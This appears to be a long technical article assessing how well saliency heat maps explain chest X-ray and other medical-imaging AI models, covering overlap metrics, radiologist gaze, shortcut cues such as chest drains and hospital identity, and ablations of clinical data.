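Even a correctly placed heat map can have a low IoU when the finding is small. A round nodule 1 centimetre across has an area of about 0.8 square centimetres, while a single Grad-CAM cell 2.5 centimetres wide covers more than 6. A map that marked only the cell containing the nodule would have an IoU of about 0.13.

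IoU also needs a threshold, because a heat map fades gradually and has no clear edge. Many researchers use Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that best separates the pixels into a bright group and a dark one. Saporta and colleagues also tried the threshold that gave the best IoU for each finding on a separate set of X-rays, and their conclusions stayed the same. Individual scores can still change, as they did when Xiong and colleagues tuned the threshold for occlusion. The hit rate needs no threshold, but it ignores all but one pixel.

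Random guesses score above zero on both measures. If a reference region covers a share *a* of the image, a point placed at random will hit it with probability *a*. Two regions of that size placed independently will have an IoU of roughly *a*/(2 − *a*), which is 0.11 when each covers 20 percent of the image and 0.43 when each covers 60 percent. The heart is also in almost the same place on every X-ray, so a program that always marked that place would score well on cardiomegaly without analysing the image.

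### How much radiologists agree with each other

Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, asked 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries to talk through chest X-rays while using a cursor to trace the areas they were considering. Across 56,248 pairs of readings, the mean IoU was 0.60. That is well above the 0.411 that Kittisut and colleagues measured with eye tracking, but the two figures are hard to compare because cursor traces are deliberate and broad ones overlap more by chance. Readers could also open the original radiology report after about two minutes, and the typical reading took 5.3 minutes, so some of the agreement may come from readers having seen the same report.

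The overlap between readers hardly depended on the disease. The median IoU was 0.637 for edema (fluid in the lungs), 0.604 for pneumothorax and 0.619 for X-rays with no finding. Since readers overlapped about as much on normal X-rays as on abnormal ones, most of the overlap probably comes from following the usual route through the image rather than from locating disease. Readers agreed almost perfectly about whether a pneumothorax was present, with a kappa of 0.92, yet their overlap for that finding was among the lowest. Overlap was also no higher among experienced readers, with a median of 0.630 for the most junior trainees and 0.602 for fully qualified radiologists.

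So 0.60 is a reasonable target for a heat map compared with cursor traces, but a poor one for a map compared with outlines of disease. Radiologists do much better when they only have to mark a single point. On X-rays from Stanford, their points fell inside the outlines other radiologists had drawn almost nine times out of ten.

### Heat maps against outlines and boxes

Those outlines come from Saporta and colleagues, who compared seven saliency methods on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, which provided a human benchmark for the heat maps. These three knew which findings were present, so to keep the comparison fair, the researchers counted only cases where the model had also detected the finding.

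Even the best combination, Grad-CAM with the convolutional network DenseNet-121, scored lower than the second group. Averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 26.6 percent lower and its hit rate 29.4 percent lower. When the study appeared in a journal in October 2022, Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reported that heat maps might not be ready for clinical use.

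These averages combine very different results for different diseases. Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2 percent below the radiologists' for lung lesions (nodules and masses), but 56.1 percent above it for consolidation, where fluid or pus fills the air spaces in part of a lung. Consolidation often lacks a sharp border, so radiologists probably outline it differently, and a broad patch of colour can match the reference better than another radiologist's outline does. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' for any finding.

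The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places on the same X-ray. A coarse grid would show all of these poorly, whatever the network had learned. For example, the model detected tubes, pacemakers and other support devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but its heat map for them had a hit rate of only 0.357. Saporta and colleagues found that the maps were better placed when the model was more confident.

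The figures may also overstate how well the method would perform in hospital use. They come from the averaged output of 30 trained networks, and the best single network had a lower IoU on every finding.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026) tested single networks at more hospitals. The researchers trained a DenseNet-121 and a transformer called ViT-B/16 on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, then tested both networks there, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The Stanford part reused the outlines and human scores that Saporta and colleagues collected, so the two studies are not fully independent. The table shows Grad-CAM's hit rates.

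| Test cases | Reference region | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 520 findings also marked by radiologists | Outline | 0.575 | 0.381 | 0.888 |
| Stanford, all 827 findings | Outline | 0.541 | 0.368 | – |
| NIH, 191 findings | Box | 0.487 | 0.188 | – |
| Hanoi, 1,243 findings | Box | 0.327 | 0.224 | – |

DenseNet-121's heat maps had a much lower hit rate in Hanoi than at NIH, even though the model ranked patients better in Hanoi. Its average AUC over ten findings was 0.893 there, compared with 0.829 at NIH, perhaps because the Hanoi labels were more reliable.

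Much of the difference between hospitals may come from the diseases in each collection. DenseNet-121's hit rate was 0.964 for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) at NIH and 0.053 for pleural thickening (a thin layer of scarring around the lung) in Hanoi. The Stanford collection has no label for pleural thickening. An overall hit rate can rise or fall with the share of enlarged hearts in the test. Because the heart is so easy to locate, a high score on cardiomegaly is weak evidence of the model's skill.

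The two networks were almost equally accurate at NIH, with average AUCs of 0.847 and 0.837, but DenseNet-121's hit rate was more than twice as high as ViT-B/16's. ViT-B/16's maps never peaked on an infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) or a pneumothorax there. Its maps had a finer grid than DenseNet-121's, with 20 by 20 cells rather than 10 by 10, so grid size can't explain its lower hit rate.

Grad-CAM may be poorly suited to transformers. The researchers also applied LIME and SHAP (which divides the model's score among the pixels) and measured how strongly each method's maps concentrated on the chest. For the transformer, LIME and SHAP correlated fairly well with each other (0.51 to 0.62), while Grad-CAM's correlations with them were between 0.08 and 0.22. Comparing several models with one saliency method therefore risks ranking them by how well the method suits each model.

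### Heat maps against gaze

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues at the University of Utah were, to their knowledge, the first to numerically compare AI heat maps with radiologists' gaze on chest X-rays. Five radiologists had read the same 91 images while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The researchers compared each radiologist's gaze with the average of the other four, then compared the heat maps with the same averages.

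The researchers' first attempt showed that a plain comparison can be misleading. One radiologist's gaze had a correlation of 0.632 with the others'. An outline of the lungs and the area between them, which contains no information about disease, scored slightly higher, at 0.637. Radiologists spend most of their time looking at the chest, so anything that covers the chest will seem to match where they look.

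To correct for this, the researchers averaged the gaze recordings from all the X-rays to get the usual pattern. They then scored each map by subtracting its correlation with that pattern from its correlation with the radiologists' gaze on the same X-ray. A random map would score zero.

| Map compared with radiologists' gaze | Plain correlation | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist's gaze | 0.632 | 0.028 |
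| Outline of the lung region | 0.637 | −0.187 |
| Grad-CAM, ordinary network | 0.437 | −0.067 |
| Grad-CAM, network with attention gates | 0.343 | 0.029 |

Attention gates are built-in masks that strengthen some parts of the feature maps and weaken others. With these gates, Grad-CAM matched the radiologists on the corrected score, and Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues concluded that heat maps can resemble a radiologist's gaze as closely as another radiologist's gaze does. This is true only in a narrow sense, because both scores are close to zero and the heat map's plain correlation was barely more than half the radiologists'. On a second corrected measure, where 0.5 is chance, the radiologists scored 0.558 and Grad-CAM 0.529. The result reflects how little radiologists' gaze departs from the usual pattern more than how well the maps match that gaze.

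The maps in this comparison also differed from those a doctor would normally see. The researchers combined the maps for all 14 labels, because gaze is not tied to one disease. Giving every label equal weight matched gaze best. When they used only the labels that the ordinary network predicted to be present, the plain correlation fell from 0.437 to 0.252. Radiologists also look for diseases that turn out to be absent, so a map for a single finding will tend to match gaze poorly even if it marks that finding perfectly.

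Agreement is no better in later results with cursor traces. Sharma and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps for a vision-language model on 300 X-rays and found a mean correlation of 0.083 with the readers' traces. Training the model on such traces did not raise the correlation.

### A radiologist's grades

Another approach is to ask a radiologist whether the heat map is good enough. Ghulam, Mittal and Ukwatta (2026) did this in *Cross-modal triage network* for a model that sorts X-rays by urgency. The model uses the referring doctor's note along with the image, and its heat map shows which of 64 image patches receive the most attention given the note. One radiologist graded 116 maps from 1 to 5.

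| Grade | Meaning | Maps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Centred on the disease | 52 | 44.8% |
| 4 | Covers the disease, with slight spillover | 11 | 9.5% |
| 3 | Overlaps, but imprecisely | 9 | 7.8% |
| 2 | Little overlap, mostly the wrong region | 13 | 11.2% |
| 1 | Fails to locate the disease | 31 | 26.7% |

Ghulam and colleagues counted the top two grades as clinically acceptable, and 54.3 percent of the maps received one of them. The average grade was about 3.3, but most maps were either very good or very bad. In most of the worst maps, the hot spot lay on medical hardware such as pacemaker leads. As in the other studies, grades varied by disease. Maps for edema averaged 4.33 and those for pleural effusion 4.03, while those for pneumothorax and lung opacity each averaged 3.00.

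The evidence behind these percentages is limited. With 116 maps, the margin of error on the 54.3 percent is about 9 points either way. The only grader was Mittal, a radiologist and one of the study's three authors, and there were no human-drawn regions for comparison. A person may also judge a map useful even if its highlighted patch spills over the edge of an effusion, which would lower its IoU score.

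It is also unclear how much the heat maps explain the model's urgency ratings. A version of the model that used only the doctor's note agreed with the urgency labels about as well as the full model did, with a weighted kappa of 0.940 compared with 0.934. A version that used only the image reached 0.449. The full model may therefore have relied mostly on the note. If so, even a perfectly placed hot spot would show little about why the model rated a patient urgent.

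Ghulam and colleagues see a safety benefit in misplaced heat maps, because a doctor who notices that the model has highlighted a pacemaker lead instead of the lung will know to distrust its answer. This assumes that misplaced maps tend to accompany wrong answers, which their grading did not test.

### Whether a heat map can reveal a wrong answer

The November 2026 study tested a version of this assumption. Across the three sites, between 47 and 66 percent of the findings that the two models flagged were false alarms, so there were many errors to catch. The researchers could not use the hit rate for these, because a false alarm has no disease for the heat map to hit. Instead, they divided the share of the heat that fell within the chest by the share of the image that the chest covered. If the chest covers 60 percent of an image and contains 90 percent of the heat, the result is 1.5, whereas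 heat spread evenly across the image gives 1.

They then calculated an AUC for how well this score ranked correct flags above wrong ones, where 0.5 is again no better than guessing. For comparison, they did the same with the model's confidence, measured by how far its output was above the threshold for a flag.

| Test site | DenseNet-121, heat map | DenseNet-121, confidence | ViT-B/16, heat map | ViT-B/16, confidence |
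|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.524 | 0.660 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.536 | 0.656 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

Confidence was only a modest guide to errors, and the heat maps were mostly close to useless. Adding them to a detector that already used confidence barely helped. For flagged findings, the largest improvement was 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011.

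For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, adding the heat map made the detector worse by 0.023. At NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the formula fitted there treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, correct flags were more likely to have concentrated maps. A hospital using the NIH formula could not have discovered this reversal without labelling its own cases.

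In Hanoi, 56.6 percent of DenseNet-121's flags were false alarms. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags reduced that share to 42.1 percent, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heat maps reduced it to 50.3 percent. At NIH, selecting flags by their heat maps raised the share slightly, from 63.6 to 64.8 percent.

There is a mathematical reason to expect little from DenseNet-121's maps. The network's last step averages each feature map over the image and adds up the averages, using a fixed weight w_k for map k and a constant b. Before the negative values are cut, Grad-CAM's map for this network is, up to a constant factor,

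M(i, j) = Σ_k w_k · A_k(i, j)

and adding up all Z cells gives

Σ_ij M(i, j) = Z · (s − b),

where s is the model's output before conversion to a score between 0 and 1. The map thus takes the evidence that the score has already added up and shows where in the image it came from. The location could still have helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. But a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence somewhere in the chest, and so does a correct flag.

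Heat maps carried some information about diseases the model had missed. When DenseNet-121 did not flag a finding, the disease was more likely to be present if the map was more concentrated. The evidence in these cases fell just short of the threshold, and most of them could already be identified from the model's confidence. With labelled cases from the new hospital, adding the maps improved the detection of missed findings by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for ViT-B/16 at Stanford. The researchers thought a hospital would do better to use such cases to adjust its thresholds.

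The main reason not to treat the test as final is that its measure is coarse. A map scores well if its heat lies anywhere in the chest, and fewer than 3 percent of DenseNet-121's flags scored below 1. The measure would count a pneumothorax map that highlights the middle of the heart as normal, but a radiologist might notice the problem. The researchers did not show the maps to radiologists, so their results don't establish how many errors a person would catch from the maps.

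## Whether it matters that a model looks elsewhere

The Hyderabad finding, as reported, establishes only that the model highlighted different regions than the radiologists did. This mismatch counts against the model only if three other things are true. The heat map must show what the model used, which many heat maps fail to do. The highlighted region must contain no real sign of the disease, meaning the model got its test score through a shortcut. And the link between the shortcut and the disease must be weaker in the patients the model is used on in practice than in the test patients. If all three are true, the model will make more errors than its test score suggests, and doctors have good reason to distrust it.

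### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

The best-known shortcut on chest X-rays is the chest drain. To treat a pneumothorax, doctors often put a tube into the space around the lung to let the air out, and the tube is visible on later X-rays. If most pneumothorax patients in a training set already have a drain, a model can lower its loss by detecting the tube, which is easier to see than the faint edge of a collapsed lung.

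Such a model does well on patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and treated, but worse on those with an undetected pneumothorax, who are the ones it could help. Overall accuracy doesn't show the difference because it mixes the two groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) measured them separately for a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH X-rays. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) gives the AUCs as 0.940 for images with drains and 0.770 for those without.

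Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and report text. They kept its image network fixed and attached 17 simple classifiers at successive depths, each trained to detect pneumothorax. The last classifier's AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap. The model's confidence rose only in the final layers, as it had in earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts confined to one spot. This is weak evidence of a shortcut, since a real sign of disease confined to one spot would presumably emerge at the same depth. Their confidence measure, the score's distance from 0.5, also doesn't show whether a drain pushed the score towards or away from pneumothorax.

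The drain labels were poor too. For patients without a pneumothorax, the labels came from a program that found a drain on 46 percent of the X-rays, which seems too many. The program also missed drains on three of five images that the researchers inspected. Errors like these mix the two groups and tend to shrink the measured difference between them, so the small difference does not rule out that MedCLIP relies on drains.

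### Hospitals standing in for disease

Some shortcuts are spread across the whole image. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2 percent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 percent at NIH and 1.0 percent in Indiana. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, so a pneumonia model could identify the hospital too and use it to predict pneumonia.

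The researchers trained a pneumonia model on NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays together. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals combined and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. The gap arose mainly because the combined figure was too high. Within a single hospital, the AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, so the model ranked patients in Indiana about as well as it ranked patients inside either of its own hospitals.

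This follows because the AUC is the share of pairs, one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, that a program ranks correctly. About 91 percent of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of those without it came from NIH. In a random pair, the chance that the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH is 0.91 × 0.80, or 73 percent. A program given only the hospital would rank all of these pairs correctly and, by guessing, half of the pairs from the same hospital. That gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program.

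To test whether models use the hospital an X-ray came from as a clue, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. In one set, the rate was 5 percent at both. In others, it was 9 percent at one hospital and 1 percent at the other. Models trained on the uneven sets had a higher AUC on new patients from the same two hospitals, but the advantage did not carry over to Indiana. This is the study's strongest evidence for a shortcut, because the researchers changed only the pneumonia rates. The Indiana figures are rough, though, since only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

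Some early falls in accuracy were much larger. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a model for CT scans whose accuracy dropped from 87.68 to 56.16 percent on another collection. A drop that large means the first score was a poor guide to performance elsewhere, but we can't tell the cause from the drop alone, because the patients, scanners and labels may all have changed at once.

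Janizek and Erion (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, came closer to identifying a cause. They trained a pneumonia model to ignore the direction of the X-ray beam, and it did better at another hospital than a standard model did. The training removed one shortcut without telling the model where radiologists look.

### Models that recognise the imaging device

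An October 2026 report that AI models can recognise the device that took a medical image is based on a June paper, *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses photoacoustic images, not X-rays. In photoacoustic imaging, a laser sends pulses of light into the body, and tissue that absorbs the light gives off ultrasound. The researchers used scans of 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries of the legs. The scans came from two machines of the same model.

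After the researchers corrected the known faults in the images, a network could still tell the machines apart perfectly. It did almost as well with a patch of tissue 3 millimetres square, about 1 percent of the image, with an AUC of 0.98. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77, so a network could easily come to rely on differences between machines wherever they helped to predict the label.

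Bender and colleagues then trained disease models on sets in which machine and disease were correlated to different degrees. In one set the correlation was 0.5. If every group were the same size, one machine would have scanned three quarters of the patients and one quarter of the healthy volunteers. They report that the resulting model's specificity differed by 50 percentage points between the two machines, compared with 7 points for a model trained without the correlation. With so few people, the 50-point gap could be anywhere from 19 to 75 points. Some bias was already evident at a correlation of 0.25.

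The biased model did well on test data in which machine and disease were still correlated. A hospital that tests a model on data with the same imbalance as the training set will therefore miss the problem.

Heat maps did show signs of the shortcut in this case. For models trained without the shortcut, the maps were brightest in the central tissue, where the disease should show. As the correlation rose, the bright areas moved above the skin and towards the edges, and at the maximum they formed an arc that matched a known noise pattern. These maps were averaged over many scans, so a map for one patient may be less clear. Since a tiny patch of tissue was enough to identify the machine, a map that was bright only in the tissue would not have ruled out the shortcut.

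### Three CT models that agreed on the answer

In *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (June 2026), Poudel and Veksler asked whether models that give the same answers also use the same parts of an image. They trained three networks to detect cancer on lung CT images from a hospital collection in Iraq. A small convolutional network was right 97.91 percent of the time, a ResNet50 98.61 percent and a vision transformer 93.75 percent. The networks' scores correlated with one another at about 0.99, but their LIME maps correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25. They concluded that the networks had reached almost identical answers through different visual reasoning.

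Networks that are nearly always right must nearly always agree, whatever evidence they use, so the agreement on answers is not very surprising. The disagreement between the maps is harder to interpret, because LIME maps can vary from run to run. The researchers used the same segments for all three networks, which removes one source of variation, but they did not report the correlation between two LIME maps of the same network. If that correlation were 0.9, the networks would probably be using different parts of the image, but if it were 0.3, the correlation of 0.25 between networks would mean very little.

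Even then, the networks might all be using real signs of cancer. A tumour has an edge, a density and often an effect on the tissue around it, and each network could rely on a different one.

The study's other result supports the Hyderabad warning more directly. In every wrong answer, the highlighted segments lay mostly outside the lungs, while in correct answers they were mostly inside. But this pattern is based on only about a dozen errors. The three accuracies fit a test set of 144 images with 3, 2 and 9 errors. The split that Poudel and Veksler describe would leave only about 119 images, but the number of errors would be similar. The much larger November 2026 comparison of X-ray models across hospitals found that heat maps were mostly close to useless for spotting errors.

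### Good evidence outside the marked region

A radiologist's outline shows where an abnormality is, but some of the evidence for it may be elsewhere. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* describes how radiologists often tell edema from pneumonia by comparing the two lungs, assessing the size of the heart and checking for congested blood vessels. The eye recordings in that study show similar comparisons. In one case, with an opacity at the base of the left lung, the radiologists looked there first and then at the same place on the right. A model that highlighted this patient's right lung could be using the same comparison, but the highlight would count as a miss when compared with an outline of the opacity.

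Gaze covers more of this evidence than an outline does, but one radiologist's gaze still seems to leave out useful parts of the image. When Kittisut and colleagues blacked out the parts of the training images that a single reader had not looked at, the resulting models did slightly worse on one outside collection than models trained without gaze. The loss disappeared when they pooled the gaze of eight readers, which covered 45.1 percent of the image instead of about a fifth. Pooling also gave the models more training images, so wider coverage may not be the only reason.

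Radiologists also use the patient's history, and the regions that different radiologists look at overlap only partly. There is often no single correct region for a model to match.

A flawed model whose heat map highlights the right place is probably more dangerous than one whose map highlights somewhere else, because the map looks reassuring. A chest drain sits in the same space as the air it removes, so a heat map from a model that detects only the tube may well overlap the radiologist's outline of the pneumothorax. A model can also use the right area and misclassify it. Pneumonia, fluid and a partly collapsed lung can all make the same area white, and a map centred on that area does not guarantee that the model has named the right one.

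### Telling a shortcut from an unfamiliar sign

To find out whether a model is using a shortcut, researchers need to vary the suspected cue and the disease independently. For drains and pneumothorax, that takes four groups of patients. The invented figures below show how often two models would be right in each group.

| Patients | Model that detects the air | Model that detects the drain |
|---|---|---|
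| Pneumothorax and drain | 90% | 90% |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 90% | 10% |
| Drain, no pneumothorax | 90% | 10% |
| Neither | 90% | 90% |

If the test set contained only patients with both the disease and a drain, or with neither, the two models would look equally good. With all four groups in equal numbers, the drain detector would be 50 percent accurate.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses this design with real X-rays. The training set has 576 patients with both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 with neither, so the drain predicts the label perfectly. The test set has 25 patients in each of the four groups, and the model's score is its accuracy in the group where it does worst. One extra error lowers a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points, so the test can detect only large effects. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026)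 describes a less extreme training set, in which 75 percent of the pneumothorax cases have a drain.

Researchers can also create the missing combinations by editing images, which lets them compare two versions of the same patient's X-ray. *RadEdit* (2023) presents a program that can remove a pneumothorax from an X-ray and leave the drain in place. If a model's score hardly changes after the edit, the model was relying on the drain or on something else that remained. This test works only if the edit removes the pneumothorax and nothing else. In one example, another program, LANCE, removed the drain along with the pneumothorax, so a change in the score could have come from either removal. In another, it left the pneumothorax but made it look like a wire.

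Newer editors are more dependable. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) reports that readers in a blinded assessment accepted 224 of 240 edits by a new program, compared with 197 of 240 by RadEdit. About one in fifteen of the new program's edits still failed, and a model might respond to traces of editing that readers cannot see.

Unfamiliar cues are harder to test, because nobody knows in advance what to vary. Editing the highlighted region can show that the model uses it, but not whether it contains a real sign of the disease. To find that out, researchers would have to compare patients from the same hospital who had received the same treatment and were imaged on the same type of machine and from the same direction. If what the model detects in the region still predicts the disease among these patients, and also does so at other hospitals,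 it is probably a real sign that radiologists don't use. If the prediction fails once these factors are equal, the model was using a shortcut. Either result is possible for the regions that the Hyderabad models highlighted.

### Training models on radiologists' gaze

Some researchers have tried to remove the mismatch by training models on recordings of where radiologists look. The gains in accuracy vary a lot. Cardiff University reported in 2025 that a model trained on the eye movements of 13 radiologists improved the diagnostic performance of other AI systems by up to 1.5 percent. The recordings covered fewer than 200 X-rays.

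CoGaze, the model in *Seeing Like Radiologists*, learned from 240,422 X-rays, of which only 1,711 had gaze recordings, and it needs no gaze data once trained. The recordings also include what the radiologists said as they looked. The researchers converted each recording into a map of how much of the radiologist's attention each patch of the image received. They then trained the model to link each spoken sentence to the patches the radiologist had been looking at.

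CoGaze can write radiology reports, which the researchers scored with a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of the findings in the model's reports that are right, with sensitivity:

F1 = 2 · precision · sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The full model had a precision of 0.555 and a sensitivity of 0.498, giving an F1 of 0.525. The fairest test of gaze compares two simpler versions that were identical except that one used gaze. Adding gaze raised the score from 0.507 to 0.522.

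A gain of 0.015 is small, and it may not come from gaze. When the researchers trained the full model with only 18 gaze recordings, it scored 0.489, which is lower than the simpler version scored with no gaze data. Scores may therefore vary by one or two hundredths for other reasons, such as chance differences between training runs.

GazeX, from *Seeing Through Experts Eyes*, also learns the order in which radiologists look. Its training data include more than 30,000 key frames from the eye recordings of five radiologists, grouped by finding. The researchers compared it with Qwen2-VL, a general vision-language model. Qwen2-VL could not give locations for individual findings, so they first trained it on boxes drawn from the same kind of gaze data. GazeX's predicted centres of gaze had correlations of 0.629 horizontally and 0.626 vertically with the radiologists' own, compared with 0.437 and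 0.370 for Qwen2-VL. Because both models were trained on gaze data, though in different ways, the comparison doesn't show what gaze adds.

The evidence on accuracy is more relevant. GazeX missed fewer findings than Qwen2-VL when the researchers compared both with the majority view of the radiologists, and removing any of its three gaze-based components made its reports less accurate. GazeX's reports had an F1 of 0.460 on MIMIC-CXR, where CoGaze scored 0.525, although the two studies may have averaged the score differently. The researchers have not yet measured whether GazeX helps radiologists miss fewer findings.

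Kittisut and colleagues ran the most thorough test of how much gaze helps, with 910 trained models. The table shows the average change in percentage points compared with models trained without gaze. F1 measures how well the models grade the severity of lung disease at Emory, and the AUCs measure how well they tell normal from abnormal X-rays in two outside collections.

| Whose gaze | F1, Emory | AUC, SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA | AUC, MIMIC-Eye |
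|---|---|---|---|
| One reader, on average | +1.87 | +0.03 | −1.40 |
| Three trainees | +5.85 | +1.93 | −0.45 |
| Five radiologists | +5.39 | +1.96 | −0.95 |
| All eight readers | +7.47 | +4.24 | +0.75 |

Gaze from any group of readers brought a significant gain at Emory, but gaze from a single reader did not. On MIMIC-Eye, the only significant change in the table is a loss when the gaze came from one reader. The reader whose gaze helped most at Emory ranked last of the eight on both outside collections, so choosing the best radiologist to learn from would not have worked.

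The type of network also mattered. With all eight readers, four of the convolutional networks gained between 10.4 and 14.8 points of F1, while a vision transformer got worse on every measure. Studies that each test only one network could therefore easily reach opposite conclusions about gaze.

Even the large gains may come partly from extra training rather than gaze. For the versions with gaze, the researchers first retrained the whole network on the masked X-rays, but for the versions without it they trained only the final part. A fairer comparison would retrain the whole network in both cases, using masks based on gaze recorded for a different patient's X-ray as the control. The number of masked images probably does not fully explain the gains, since the five radiologists supplied 68 percent more of them than the three trainees but brought a slightly smaller gain.

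Kittisut and colleagues did not test whether gaze training moved the models' heat maps closer to the radiologists' gaze. Higher accuracy also doesn't show that a model has stopped using shortcuts. Radiologists routinely check an X-ray for tubes and other foreign material, so a model could learn to follow their gaze closely and still diagnose a pneumothorax from the drain used to treat it.

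## What a fall in accuracy shows when data are removed

The Hyderabad models were less accurate without extra diagnostic data, and a fall like this can have three causes. First, the data may have held useful evidence that the X-ray lacked. Second, the model may have relied on the data instead of learning to read the X-ray. Third, the model may have been trained only on complete records and so handled incomplete ones badly. Only the second and third causes count against the model.

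### How other data reach the model

Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, built a simple multimodal model. One network condensed each X-ray into 1,024 numbers, and another condensed the clinical indication, the referring doctor's reason for requesting the X-ray, into 768. The model joined the two lists end to end, added a marker showing which inputs were present, and passed everything to a small network that scored five findings. A model like this can also take laboratory values, as a few more numbers in the list.

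Vision-language models usually take in the other data as text. *ModaLens* (Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of MedGemma that turns the X-ray into 256 tokens, followed by the words of the report and the question. A user could add a history, an earlier report or blood results to the same prompt. Labels normally serve only as the answers during training, but they can reach the input indirectly if the model also receives the report from which a program extracted them.

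Researchers can run an ablation by blanking one input of a finished model or by training a second model without that input, which takes more computation. The two methods can give very different results, and a report that accuracy "fell without the data" could describe either.

### Separating the causes

The figures below are invented. They describe a model trained on X-rays and patient histories, and a second model trained on the X-rays alone.

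| Model | Input at the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with histories | X-ray and history | 90% |
| Trained with histories | X-ray, history blanked | 74% |
| Trained on X-rays alone | X-ray | 86% |

Blanking the history lowers the first model's accuracy by 16 points, from 90 to 74 percent. Only 4 of those points reflect lost information, because a second model, trained to work without the history, still reaches 86 percent. The first model loses the other 12 because it depends on the history and fails to use evidence in the X-rays. A hospital could avoid the 12-point loss by switching to the second model whenever the history is missing.

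Two causes could still contribute to the 12-point fall. The first model may have relied on the history and never learned to read the X-rays properly. Or it may read them well but give poor answers when the history field is empty, because it never saw an empty field in training. Researchers can separate these causes by filling the field with ordinary text unrelated to the disease. If accuracy then rises from 74 to 82 percent, the empty field accounts for about 8 of the 12 points and reliance on the history for about 4.

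Developers can also hide inputs at random during training so that blanks are familiar to the model. Shahid and Iqbal hid the text 30 percent of the time when training one of their models, but they did not test that model with inputs missing.

The subtraction is only as reliable as the second model. If that model is poorly trained, the history will seem more valuable than it is. If the model uses shortcuts within the image, the history will seem less valuable than it is.

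### When the history should change the answer

Suppose an X-ray shows a shadow that is five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. This figure is the shadow's likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule gives the probability of pneumonia after the X-ray:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

If a patient had a 10 percent chance of pneumonia before the X-ray, the odds were 1 to 9. Multiplying by five gives odds of 5 to 9, or a 36 percent chance. If another patient, with a fever and a cough, already had a 40 percent chance, the odds were 2 to 3 and become 10 to 3, or a 77 percent chance. The same shadow should lead to different conclusions about these two patients, but a model without their histories has to give both the same score. If removing the histories made no difference to a model's accuracy, the model might not be using relevant evidence.

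A model that uses the history can still mislead a doctor who knows the history too. Suppose 10 percent of all patients sent for an X-ray have pneumonia, and the model correctly gives the second patient a 77 percent probability. A doctor who thinks this figure comes from the image alone will conclude that the X-ray raised the probability from 10 to 77 percent, which implies a likelihood ratio of 30. Applying that ratio to the patient's 40 percent probability before the X-ray gives 95 percent, which is too high because the doctor has counted the fever and cough twice.

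Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, argue that a model's usefulness depends partly on whether it detects visible signs of disease or infers a history that the doctor already knows. They first predicted the labels of chest X-rays using only the discharge summaries of earlier hospital stays, with AUCs from 0.57 to 0.77 across 13 findings. They then tested an image model on pairs of patients with similar predicted risks, only one of whom had the finding. Its AUC for pneumothorax fell from 0.879 on the ordinary test set to 0.722 on these pairs, and for pleural effusion from 0.92 to 0.85.

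The image model never received the summaries, so it may have picked up some of the history from the X-rays. A pacemaker, for example, is visible on an X-ray and is a sign of heart disease. If so, deleting the history from a model's input still leaves some of that information in the image. But Wang and colleagues could not rule out the simpler explanation that high-risk patients without a disease often have X-rays much like those of patients who have it.

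### Radiologists with and without the history

*The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies, 16 of which measured accuracy. In most of those 16, radiologists were more accurate when they had clinical information. Typically, the same readers interpreted the same images twice, weeks or months apart. The studies were of moderate quality, with a median score of 4 out of 9.

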